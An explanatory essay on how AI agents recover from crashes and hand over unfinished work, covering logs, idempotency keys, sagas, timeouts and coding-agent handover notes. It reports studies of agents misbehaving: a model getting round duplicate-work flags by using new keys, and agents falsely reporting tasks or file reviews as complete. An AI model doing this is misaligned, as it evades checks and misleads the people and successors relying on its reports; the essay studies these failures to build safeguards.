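Databases use write-ahead logging to survive crashes. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, may change a data file only after it has saved a description of the change to a log in permanent storage, according to the *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* section of its manual. After a crash, it reads the log and repeats any change that had not yet reached the files.

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) jokingly credits the invention of logging to the Greek legend of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string let him retrace his steps, but he could not undo killing the Minotaur. Hansel and Gretel could have followed their trail of crumbs home, or their parents could have followed it to them, if a bird had not eaten it. Gray concludes that a log must be more durable than crumbs, for example by being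 copied to several devices that are unlikely to fail together.

An agent can use the same method for the invoice. It writes "about to pay INV-42" in the log, pays, and writes "paid INV-42". Then it writes "about to send receipt", sends it, and writes "receipt sent". If the agent crashes, its successor can tell from the last entry where to begin.

| Last entry in the log | What the successor can conclude |
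|---|---|
| No entry | The agent has not tried to pay, so the successor can |
| About to pay INV-42 | The payment may or may not have gone through |
| Paid INV-42 | The successor must not pay, and still has to send the receipt |
| About to send receipt | The receipt may or may not have gone out |
| Receipt sent | Only the check on delivery remains |

If an agent logs payments only after making them, it could stop after paying an invoice but before logging the payment, and its successor would pay the invoice again.

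A database can repeat a change that may not have gone through. Setting a customer's postcode to a certain value twice, for example, has the same result as setting it once. Gray requires this of every operation that a database may have to redo after a crash. Usually, each object has a version number, and the recovery program skips the change if the object is already at the intended version. Repeating a $500 payment would send another $500, so payments need a similar safeguard.

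### Requests that are safe to repeat

In a draft internet standard, Jena calls an operation idempotent if performing it several times has the same result as performing it once. A payment service can make its payments idempotent by accepting a key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The payment company Stripe explains in *Idempotent requests* that it saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result for any later request with the same key, instead of making a new payment.

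With such a service, the handover of INV-42 might go as follows:

1. The agent writes the key "pay-INV-42" in its log and sends the payment request with it.
2. The service makes the payment, but the connection fails and the confirmation is lost.
3. The agent crashes, and its successor finds the key in the log.
4. The successor sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service recognises the key and returns the original confirmation, so the supplier receives the money once.

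An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments only for a limited time. Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a request with a deleted key as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises retrying a request only within the first 24 hours, and after that stopping to find out what happened. A successor that reuses Friday's key on Monday could pay the invoice twice.

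The instructions for a test called *RetryBench* (2026) describe two further limits. A key does not prevent a duplicate of a request sent with a different key, or of an earlier request sent without one. Even a careful successor that creates its own key therefore has no protection against repeating its predecessor's request, so the predecessor has to pass on its key and the time it first used it.

Models can't be relied on to keep track of keys. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a small pilot with 17 interrupted tasks and one modest open model, gpt-oss-20b. The model had to give each operation a key, and reusing that key would have prevented a second effect. But when the model rewrote its program after a failure, it gave new keys to operations it had already performed. In one version of the pilot, the system flagged three repeats of completed work, and the model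 got around all three flags by using a new key.

The harness could instead build the key from the content of the request, such as the payee and the amount. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries from a larger sample. But in 30 episodes, the same keys would also have matched actions the task required, such as putting a product back in a shopping cart after emptying it. Similarly, two legitimate $500 payments to one supplier would look like a repeat. It is safer for the harness to assign one key to each intended payment and use it for every attempt, whichever model makes it.

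### Sagas and compensation

Some tasks involve several organisations, so no single database can undo them. Gray's example is a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel for a customer. Each booking takes effect as soon as the company accepts it. If the customer cancels, the travel agent can't erase the bookings and has to cancel each one. Gray calls these cancellations compensating transactions.

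*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) turned this into a general method for long database jobs, which held on to resources and delayed shorter ones. A saga splits a long job into a sequence of smaller transactions. The system guarantees that either all of them succeed or compensating transactions amend whatever was done. DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* labels each step Ti and its compensation Ci.

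| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Book the flight | C1: cancel the flight |
| T2 | Reserve the car | C2: cancel the car |
| T3 | Book the hotel | C3: cancel the hotel |

If the hotel is full, T3 fails and the system runs C2 and then C1. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which applies the method to AI agents by preparing the compensations when it plans the work.

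Gray wanted users to be able to see the list of compensations, so that they would know what had happened and what they still had to do or undo. The list is useful to a successor too. He also allowed for steps that no program could reverse. For these, the compensation might only send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

A compensation is a new action and does not erase the effects of the original one. If an agent books an airline seat and later cancels it, someone else who wanted that seat may already have booked another flight. A refund may incur a fee, and it can time out just as the payment did. Undoing a step is also not always right. Suppose the agent has paid INV-42 and the receipt bounces because of a misspelled address. A strict saga would refund the payment, although the user wanted the invoice paid and the agent only needs the correct address.

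### Why a sent email is harder

None of these tools can recall an email that someone has read. The log can show that the agent was about to send it. A key would prevent a second copy only if the mail service accepted keys, and many don't. The closest thing to a compensation is another email with a correction or an apology. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray gave other examples of actions that can't be undone, including drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

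Restoring the agent from a checkpoint doesn't help either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Software can always roll back the agent's knowledge by truncating its history, but it can only partly roll back the changes. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before it sent the email has no record of sending it, even though the recipient still has it. A harness that restores an agent should therefore add any external actions taken since the checkpoint to the agent's context, or the agent will probably repeat them.

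### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

The hardest case is a request that times out, meaning that no answer arrives within the time allowed. The request may never have reached the service, it may have succeeded with only the confirmation lost, or the service may still carry it out later. The agent sees the same error in all three cases.

A successor that checks for the payment and pays only if it finds none can still pay twice, because the service may not have processed the original request yet. The check works if the request was lost or the payment is already visible. Suppose the agent's request times out at 10:00. The successor checks the account at 10:01, finds no payment and pays. At 10:05 the service carries out the original request and pays the supplier a second time.

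*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Until 10:05, everything the successor can observe is the same whether the original request is lost or slow. If the successor waits, finds nothing and pays again, it will pay twice whenever the original request takes longer than the wait. If it never pays again, the invoice will stay unpaid whenever the original request was lost. The proof doesn't apply if the service guarantees a maximum time in flight, because the successor can wait that long and then check. It also doesn't apply if both requests carry the same key.

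Li then tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on tasks with six simulated services, such as billing, email and software deployment. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate when instructed to do everything exactly once.

| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still in flight | 56% |
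| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strong models had evidently learned to check before repeating a request, which is why they did so well in the first case. In the second, they checked too early. Some agents waited, but they allowed only for the delay before a completed action becomes visible, not for the unknown time until the service acted. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again caused a duplicate. In the third case there was no error to react to, so only a key sent with the first request could have helped.

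Waiting worked well when the delay was short and predictable. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait got only 84% right, and runs took about 50 minutes on average. With the same varied delays, letting agents attach a key to every request got 92% right in less than a minute. In Li's simulation, only two of the eleven kinds of request that needed a key accepted one, and Li suspects that many real services are worse.

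An unreliable check of past actions may do more harm than no check. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the strong models asked a person in 87% of runs and caused duplicates in 13%. When they could look up past actions, they caused duplicates in about 30% of runs because they relied on results that did not yet include the pending request.

Agents also reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. A successor that inherits such a report has no reason to look for a second payment, so the harness should pass on the raw record of timeouts and retries as well as the agent's account. People who ask an agent to pay an invoice rarely think to add "only once", and when Li removed the instruction to act exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in the cases that an immediate check could have resolved.

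### Preventing a second payment is only part of recovery

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how much each tool contributes. Xu built a harness with a log of actions, requests that are safe to repeat, and reconciliation, a recovery step that queries the outside service to find out what happened. Xu deliberately crashed the harness at different points. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full system never repeated an effect, while three simpler systems each repeated effects 117 times.

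Xu then switched off reconciliation. The system still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. A successor in this position would not pay INV-42 twice, but it wouldn't know whether there was a receipt to send.

The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. Xu replayed stored model responses, so the comparison leaves out the time a model takes to respond. For an agent that pays a few invoices an hour, the slowdown would hardly matter. A more serious drawback is that the system would not mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When Xu caused evidence saving to fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved.

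A system can go wrong even if it never repeats an action. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which a program written by an agent had failed partway through without an injected fault. They estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries left harm behind, though the rate may be lower for today's best models, since only 9 of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. In the rest, the agent deleted data or took a wrong new action, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for or emptying a cart that the user had filled earlier. To avoid these other errors, a successor needs a clear statement of what is left to do as well as a list of actions not to repeat.

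### Completing only what remains

Deng and colleagues turn this into a condition that any continuation of a task must meet:

Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; F) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

Here σ is the sequence of actions the successor takes, s is the state the work has reached, F is the fixed progress, O is the set of open obligations, and ∧ means "and". First, the successor's actions must be possible from the current state, so it can't attach a receipt file nobody has created. Second, they must be consistent with the confirmed choices and the completed actions, so it can't pay INV-42 again or switch to another invoice. Third, they must finish everything still owed, so it can't report success without sending the receipt.

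Commitment-Frontier Residual Completion is a method for taking over a task after an irreversible step. It is meant for systems in which a cheap model starts a task and a stronger one takes over when the task gets difficult. It has three stages.

Before the successor proposes anything, the system draws up a contract from the request, the history and the receipts that the tools returned. Here, the contract treats the choice of INV-42 and its payment as settled. It lists delivering the receipt as the only open obligation, and allows sending and checking but not paying. Fixed rules produce most of the contract, though in conversational tasks a language model has to extract the obligations from the request. The system then freezes the contract. If the successor wrote its own list of remaining work, it could leave out the receipt, and nothing in its plan would reveal the omission.

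The successor next makes a complete plan of what it intends to do before changing anything real. Where possible, it practises on a copy of the environment. For example, it might "send" the receipt there and use the returned message number to look up the delivery status. The real message will have a different number, so the plan refers to whatever number the sending step returns. The finished plan shows which steps depend on which, and which obligation each step is meant to meet.

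The system compares the whole plan with the contract before allowing any real change. It rejects a plan that repeats the payment, leaves an obligation uncovered or relies on information that no step provides. It runs an approved plan step by step and accepts an obligation as met only when it has a real receipt for it. If a step fails after something real has changed, the system ends the attempt, leaves the successful steps in place and draws up a new contract from the new state.

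Checking the successor's whole plan catches a missing step, such as sending the receipt, before the successor acts. Checking one step at a time would stop a second payment, but it can't catch a missing step until the successor declares that it has finished. By then, the successor may have taken other steps that nobody can reverse.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of simulated tasks, including customer service for a shop and an airline. When GPT-5.4-mini started and GPT-5.5 took over, they completed 70.8% of tasks on average, at 34.6% of the cost of using GPT-5.5 alone, which completed 69.6%. Another pair of OpenAI models also completed 70.8%, at 22.0% of the cost of using the stronger model alone, which completed 70.0%. The scores are close enough to call the quality equal. Some of the saving comes from using a cheaper model to start the tasks.

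A second experiment shows more clearly what the handover method adds. Each version takes over from GPT-5.4-mini at the same points, and the costs are totals for all five sets of tasks.

| How GPT-5.5 took over | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| It simply carried on | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With a frozen contract | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With a contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
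| With the plan checked before execution | 70.8% | $38.80 |

GPT-5.4-mini completed about 58.5% of the tasks by itself, so calling in the stronger model without further help cost a lot and added almost nothing. Even with the full method, a stronger successor can't make up for every bad start. When Claude Haiku 4.5 began the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol took over, the pair scored 5 points lower than Sol alone.

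The weakness of this approach is that the contract can omit required work. In an audit, it contained 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks still required. The six it missed were updates that the request implied without naming what to update. For INV-42, a missing obligation might be to mark the invoice as settled in the company's accounts. Later checks happened to block four of the six cases, but in the other two the system reported success with work left undone. Because the contract is frozen, the successor can't add a missing obligation even if it notices one. Deng and colleagues prove that a successful continuation meets the contract, but it meets the user's request only if the contract is complete.

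The method also doesn't cover obligations that no tool records, such as telling the user that the payment included a late fee. For tasks where an omission would cause serious problems, the operator could show the contract to the user before freezing it. A list with one fixed payment and one open delivery takes a few seconds to read, and the user is most likely to notice that the accounts are missing.

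### Narrowing down what may have happened

The contract depends on trustworthy receipts, which a successor doesn't have after a timeout. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation. The system it describes lists every state of the world that fits the evidence so far, then removes those that contradict each new observation.

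Suppose that the payment of INV-42 times out at 10:00, that the service's list of payments is always up to date, and that the service guarantees to carry out or drop every request within ten minutes.

| Evidence | Request lost | Payment made | Request in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout at 10:00 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| No payment on the list at 10:01 | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
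| No payment on the list at 10:11 | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |

At 10:11 the successor can safely pay. If the payment had appeared on the list, the successor would have skipped paying and sent the receipt. Without the ten-minute guarantee, the last column would stay "possible" however long the successor waited. If the list were slow to update, the evidence in the middle column would be weaker too.

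The system allows an action only if it would cause no new violation in any of the remaining states, even a very unlikely one. It uses probabilities to choose among permitted actions, but not to override this rule. Even if there is a 99% chance that the first payment failed, the system doesn't let the agent pay again without a valid key. It certifies a task as complete only if the goal is met in every remaining state and will still be met after any pending requests arrive. While one step is uncertain, the agent may continue with others that don't depend on it.

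If the evidence runs out, the agent hands the task over. Zhu and colleagues list six things that the handoff record should contain. In the case of INV-42 at 10:01, they could look like this:

| Item | Entry for INV-42 |
|---|---|
| The requests, each tied to its purpose | Pay INV-42, sent at 09:59 without a key |
| Known effects | None confirmed |
| Unresolved alternatives | The request was lost, or it is still in flight |
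| Remaining obligations | Make sure INV-42 is paid once; send the receipt |
| Permitted next actions | Check the list again after 10:10; do not pay before then |
| Resources used | One payment request, one check, two minutes |

The third item is the most likely to be missing from an ordinary handover note. If a form has only "done" and "to do" fields, the agent has to list the payment under one of them, and either entry may be wrong.

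Zhu and colleagues first compared several ways of choosing the next action in 37 simulated situations. Their planner, which looks several steps ahead, safely completed 28, the same number as two sets of fixed rules and a simpler method that looked one step ahead. The planner saved a few units of simulated fees but took about 9.5 seconds to make all its choices, compared with 0.14 seconds for one of the rule sets. In one further case the goal had been met, but no available evidence could prove it, so the system correctly did not certify it.

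They then gave two small open models the same evidence, with or without the planner's recommendation for the next step. With the recommendation, the models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks instead of 9, and made 76 false claims of completion instead of 218. The system's safety check blocked harmful actions in both versions, so the difference was in how much work got done. Since the fixed rules had done as well as the planner, recommendations based on those rules might have helped just as much, but the study didn't test this.

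The whole setting was synthetic. The system received a complete list of the possible starting states and of the ways future attempts could turn out, far more than a real payment company publishes. If the true state is missing from that list, the safety guarantee no longer holds. The researchers also tested the models on situations from the same families they had used to develop the system. The study counted handoffs, but nobody took over a task after one, so the six-part record is a sensible proposal that still needs a test with a real successor.

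### Putting the steps in a safer order

An agent can avoid many of these difficulties by arranging its work before it does anything final. Gray's rule is to delay irreversible actions until everything else in the transaction is certain not to be undone. The system keeps a numbered list of the delayed actions and carries them out at the end. If a crash forces it to go through the list again, it uses the numbers to discard duplicates. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents. Its software holds irreversible actions until the whole group is ready to become final, and drops them if the agent fails before then.

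Before paying the invoice, the agent should do all the reversible work: read the invoice, confirm the choice with the user, check that nobody has already paid, and draft the email to go with the receipt. If it stops during this work, its successor can start again without harm. The payment can't come last, because the receipt doesn't exist until the agent has paid, but the agent can send the receipt immediately afterwards, before starting another job.

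When a task involves several groups of linked steps, the agent should also finish each group before starting the next. Suppose the user wants three invoices paid and a receipt sent for each. An agent that makes all three payments before sending any receipts may stop with three receipts missing. If it sends each receipt before starting the next payment, at most one will be missing. If nothing else determines the order within a group, it makes sense to start with the step most likely to fail, because a failure there leaves no earlier step to repair.

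Before the first irreversible step, the agent should check that it can complete the rest. It needs the recipient's address, permission to send email, and enough time and budget for both actions. If the address is missing, it should ask the user before it pays. It should make these checks shortly before the payment, since a permission can expire within hours. At this stage, the agent should also choose the key for the payment and save it where a successor will find it.

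Delaying a payment can be as irreversible as making it. The discount on an invoice may expire at noon, or a seller may give the last seat to someone else. In such cases the agent may have to pay before it has settled everything else. It should then record which checks it skipped, so that a successor who finds INV-42 paid at 11:58 with no address for the receipt knows to ask the user for one.

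## Coding agents that inherit unfinished work

An unfinished program is usually easier to take over than a half-finished payment, because the successor can read the files, run them and return to an earlier version. The hard part is understanding the files, which show the current code but seldom why the last agent changed it or what else that agent tried. Coding also suits experiments on handovers, because automatic tests can show whether the successor finished the job.

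### How Anthropic's agents leave work for each other

In November 2025 Anthropic described what happened when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 across many context windows with only a brief instruction, such as to build a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tended to attempt everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature it hadn't documented. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Compaction didn't prevent this because its summaries were not always clear. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would find that much of the app already existed and declare the job finished.

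Anthropic's remedy was to use the first session for preparation. That session creates four things:

- a list of everything the app must do, which ran to more than 200 features for the claude.ai copy, each marked as failing;
- a progress file, in which every session logs what it has done;
- a start-up script that launches the app, so that later sessions don't have to work out how;
- a first commit in Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files. A commit is a saved version with a short description.

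In each later session, the agent reads the notes, runs the script and works on one feature. It then commits the code and updates the progress file. The code it leaves should be orderly enough for a developer to start on something new without cleaning up first.

Each entry in the feature list describes a goal and how to test it. For the "new chat" button, the test is to open the main page, click the button, and check that a new conversation opens with a welcome screen and appears in the sidebar. The list makes it harder to stop too early, because an agent that finds 150 working features will also find 50 marked as failing. According to a summary of the same work, Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because models were less likely to overwrite or corrupt it than ordinary formatted text.

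Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends that the progress file cover the current status, completed tasks, measured accuracy, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed. The guide lists the failed approaches as the most important part, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. A sample entry names an equation solver that couldn't handle the problem and its replacement. The guide also recommends that agents run the tests and then commit after every meaningful piece of work. A crash then loses only uncommitted work.

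In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports that compaction alone didn't stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early. The harness therefore cleared the context window and started a new agent from a written handover note, until Opus 4.5 made restarts unnecessary. A restart takes extra time and tokens, and the new agent depends entirely on the note. The note remains useful even without planned restarts, because a crash can force a restart at any time.

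### Handovers as an obligation on agents

Most projects treat such notes as good practice, but GovZero's *Agent Session Handoff Obligations*, part of a rulebook for AI coding agents, requires them. An agent must write a handover before it ends a session with unfinished work, when it switches to a different piece of work, and whenever a person asks for one. It should also write one after more than two hours of focused work. Software rejects a handover if any of its seven sections is missing or contains only placeholder text, if it includes a password or similar secret, or if it refers to a file that doesn't exist.

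The rules also apply to the successor, which may not silently ignore a handover and must acknowledge the note's age and first next step before starting anything new. It can resume directly from a note less than a day old, but a person must verify a note more than three days old. Extensive code changes can make a note count as stale sooner. This is sensible because a note can be out of date within an hour if someone rewrites the file it describes.

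A crashed agent can't write a handover before its session ends, so the rule doesn't cover the successor that most needs one. The software checks that a file exists, but it can't check whether the note describes the file correctly.

### What a takeover costs without notes

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much notes help. The title refers to the extra work a successor must do because its predecessor left too little information. The researchers took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests that show whether a repair works. Each task would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, began every task, and the researchers froze the files at up to three points: after its first edit to the code, after its first check of an edited version, and after its first edit following a failed check. This produced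 181 interruption points.

At each point a successor received the original task, the frozen files and one of four handovers:

- nothing more than the files;
- the full trace, meaning everything the first agent had done and seen;
- a summary in ordinary prose;
- a structured note with fixed fields.

The successors were Qwen itself and two other open models of similar size, Gemma and Devstral. The study ran each successor from each of the 181 points with each of the four handovers, for a total of 2,172 runs. It counted events, which are the successor's actions and the results its tools returned.

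| Successor and measure | Files only | Full trace | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen, tasks solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma, median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Gemma, tasks solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral, median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Devstral, tasks solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

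Successors with any kind of record, whether a trace or a note, processed 42 to 63% fewer tokens than those with only the files. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the notes, but for Qwen the reduction was around a million tokens per takeover, and reading the first agent's log once would use only a small part of that.

Successors given the full trace needed the fewest events, but their first prompt was about nine times as long as it was with a note. With Qwen, the trace therefore used more tokens overall than the summary (811,000 compared with 602,000), even though the successor took fewer steps. For a task that lasts days, the trace might not fit in the context window.

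Notes had less effect on whether the successor solved the task. The full trace produced statistically significant gains for all three models. The two kinds of note did so only for Devstral, and the gains of 1.1 to 5.0 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance.

Much of Devstral's improvement with a summary came from breaking fewer finished repairs. A successor with no record of why a line of code is there may well change it by mistake. At 61 of the interruption points, the first agent had already fixed the fault. Given only the files, Devstral had no record of this and broke 14 of the repairs. Given a summary, it broke one, which accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved.

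At the 110 points where the first agent had not fixed the fault but had broken nothing else, most attempts failed whatever form the handover took. Qwen solved 23.6% with the files alone and 28.2% with a summary, its best result. Notes save a successor from repeating work, but if the first agent never found a fix, the successor still has to work one out.

The benefit also depended on when the first agent stopped. These are the shares of tasks that Qwen solved as successor:

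| First agent stopped after | Points | Files only | Full trace | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its first edit | 75 | 49.3% | 50.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Its first check | 75 | 48.0% | 56.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| An edit following a failed check | 31 | 35.5% | 48.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% |

After a single edit, the files already show most of what the first agent could report. After a failed check, the first agent knows which attempt failed and what the error was, but the code may show neither. Successors with only the files needed the most events here, with medians of 122 for Qwen and 191 for Devstral. The last row has so few cases that the trace's lead of almost 13 points amounts to four tasks. For Gemma, the summary lowered the success rate in this group and the structured note left it unchanged.

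The reduction in events was more consistent. KC and Budathoki repeated the study with each of the three models as the first agent, and the full trace lowered the median number of events in all nine pairs. All three models are fairly small, so the reduction might differ with a stronger successor.

### A structured note, field by field

The structured note in this study has 14 fields. Software fills in half of them from the log and the files, and a model writes the rest. In the invented example below, an agent was repairing a booking program that rejected 29 February even in leap years.

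| Field | Filled in by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State of the changes | Software | One source file edited |
| Changed source files | Software | dates.py |
| Other files found | Software | scratch.txt |
| Latest check | Software | The tests in test_dates.py |
| Result since the last edit | Software | Failed |
| Evidence from that check | Software | 11 tests pass; the test for the year 2100 fails |
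| Overall state | Software | Needs completion |
| Understanding of the problem | Model | The program should accept 29 February, but only in leap years |
| Work completed | Model | It now accepts the date in any year divisible by four |
| Evidence seen | Model | It accepts 29 February 2028 |
| Failures seen | Model | It also accepts 29 February 2100, which won't exist |
| Remaining uncertainty | Model | Whether the invoicing code has its own date rule |
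| How to undo the work | Model | Restore the old version of dates.py |
| Recommended next action | Model | Add the exception for century years and run the tests again |

Software should fill in the result of the check by copying it from the log, because a model might give an earlier, successful result instead. Only the model can give its own diagnosis of the problem. The same division of labour suited the handover reports on simulated patients, where the log was accurate and the workers supplied know-how.

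The note has no field for approaches the agent considered and abandoned. It covers failed checks, but an agent may reject an approach without testing it, for instance because it would break an older version of the program. Given how much weight Anthropic places on failed approaches, a separate field for them seems worthwhile.

Structured notes with fixed fields helped in some cases and hurt in others. In one matched case, only the successor with the structured note solved the task, because the note recorded the fault, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial repair. In another, the structured note left it unclear whether the checks had passed, and the successor that used it failed, while those given the summary or the full trace succeeded. In a third, only the successor with the full trace succeeded.

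### Structured state compared with the most recent messages

A simple way to shorten a history that is too long is to keep only the end. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a structured account of the same length works better. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks and six receiving models. GPT-4.1 wrote the structured accounts, which list facts, decisions, past actions and remaining work.

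In 300 of the tasks, an agent had begun investigating a software fault, and the receiving model had to name the relevant lines of code. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses relevant lines or lists irrelevant ones. All six models scored 0.114 to 0.162 higher with structured state. GPT-5.4, for example, rose from 0.075 to 0.229. In 217 of these tasks, the first agent had seen a relevant file early on, but the most recent messages no longer mentioned any relevant file. The structured state kept 93% of the relevant file names that the agent had seen, while the recent messages kept 13%.

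The other 739 tasks were synthetic. The receiving model had to continue a conversation, handle an order or report on unfinished coding work, while respecting earlier decisions and completed steps. Li and colleagues scored each task on 8 to 17 requirements. The table shows the average share of requirements met and, in brackets, the share of tasks in which the model met them all.

| Receiving model | Recent messages | Structured state | Full history |
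|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% (44.7%) | 92.8% (52.1%) | 94.5% (57.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% (41.1%) | 91.1% (50.2%) | 92.8% (52.1%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3% (35.0%) | 89.5% (47.2%) | 92.7% (55.3%) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.7% (36.7%) | 89.8% (47.2%) | 92.4% (51.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 78.0% (30.7%) | 85.8% (42.9%) | 90.7% (53.9%) |
| Kimi K2 | 82.8% (27.5%) | 79.5% (36.5%) | 88.9% (42.2%) |

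Kimi K2 met fewer requirements on average with structured state but completed 67 more tasks perfectly. It got better at continuing conversations and worse at handling orders. An operator who chose a handover format based on the other five models' averages would have made Kimi worse at orders, so a format is worth testing with the model that will read it.

Every model did best with the full history but still failed many tasks. GPT-5.4 met all the requirements in 57.9% of tasks with the full history, and in 85.3% when the researchers told it the expected state. Even with the full history, the model often failed to work out what state the task was in.

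The evidence that structured state improves perfect completion is weaker than the table suggests. When Li and colleagues also required the model to repeat the order's status in a particular field, structured state did worse than recent messages for five of the six models. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the large change from adding one requirement shows that the result depends heavily on the scoring.

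The results of HSC-Bench and *Handoff Debt* also seem to conflict on prose summaries. Successors in *Handoff Debt* did about as well with summaries as with structured notes, but on HSC-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored lower with a summary than with the recent messages. Some HSC-Bench summaries were truncated to fit the length limit, though structured state still scored higher where the summary was intact. The tasks may explain more of the difference. HSC-Bench tasks mostly require reporting particular facts, which a structured account is likely to list, while *Handoff Debt* tasks require a working repair.

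A successor doesn't always act on a clear record. In one order task, the handover listed the address update as complete and the final report as the only remaining step. DeepSeek and Qwen each updated the address again, and Qwen never submitted the report. Such mistakes were rare, occurring twice in 114 runs with equally explicit records. Repeating an address update does little harm, but a payment needs a safeguard outside the model, such as the idempotency key for INV-42.

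### Reports that claim too much

A note can also mislead because the agent that wrote it overrated its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success.

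In one case, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the new code skipped any instruction that began with a comment, and every instruction began with one. A successor who looked only at the changed files might have believed the report, since the agent had in fact added the code.

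Agents also overstate how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files that fitted easily within their context windows. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 opened every file more often than any other model, in 47 of 100 runs, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53. Agents that made this false claim missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A successor who is told that all files were reviewed has no reason to look for unopened ones.

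Agents' admissions of incomplete work seem more trustworthy than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial work or failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern suggests that a successor with little time should check the work listed as finished before the work listed as unfinished.

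Asking an agent how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models succeeded at 22 to 35% of their tasks, and all three systematically overestimated their chances of success.

Having a separate agent check the work is more promising. In its 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports that agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, so it had a second agent grade the work. Before the first agent wrote any code for a feature, the two agreed in writing on what would count as done. The second agent then used the app as a customer would and found, for example, that the record button in a music program switched on and off but recorded nothing.

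In one comparison, an agent working alone built a game maker that looked finished, but its game ignored the player's input. Adding a planner and a separate evaluator produced a working game at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison included only one run of each setup, so it is weak evidence of how often the extra cost is worthwhile. The evaluator also needed adjusting, because early versions found real faults but rated them as minor and approved the work.

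Comparing the report with the log takes less work. Yang and colleagues built a checker that does this using GPT-6 Astra. It reached 93% on a score that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. A harness could run such a check on every handover note if it has kept the log.

### Notes that have gone out of date

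A note that was true when an agent wrote it can later become false. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short notes about a business and let them look up the records behind two. One note said that the company had lost customers because of a certain discount and that nobody should offer it again. A newer record withdrew the ban. The agents checked that note only about one time in five, and they followed the outdated ban in roughly three quarters of their decisions.

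The agents' mistake was in choosing what to check. Whenever they looked up the right record in the two main runs, they followed the newer information. A one-sentence rule telling them to prioritize notes that limit an action they are considering nearly eliminated the mistake. The test was designed so that the outdated note ruled out the most tempting action, and Nakayashiki doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. Successors should obey a ban until they find that someone has withdrawn it, even while they are checking it.

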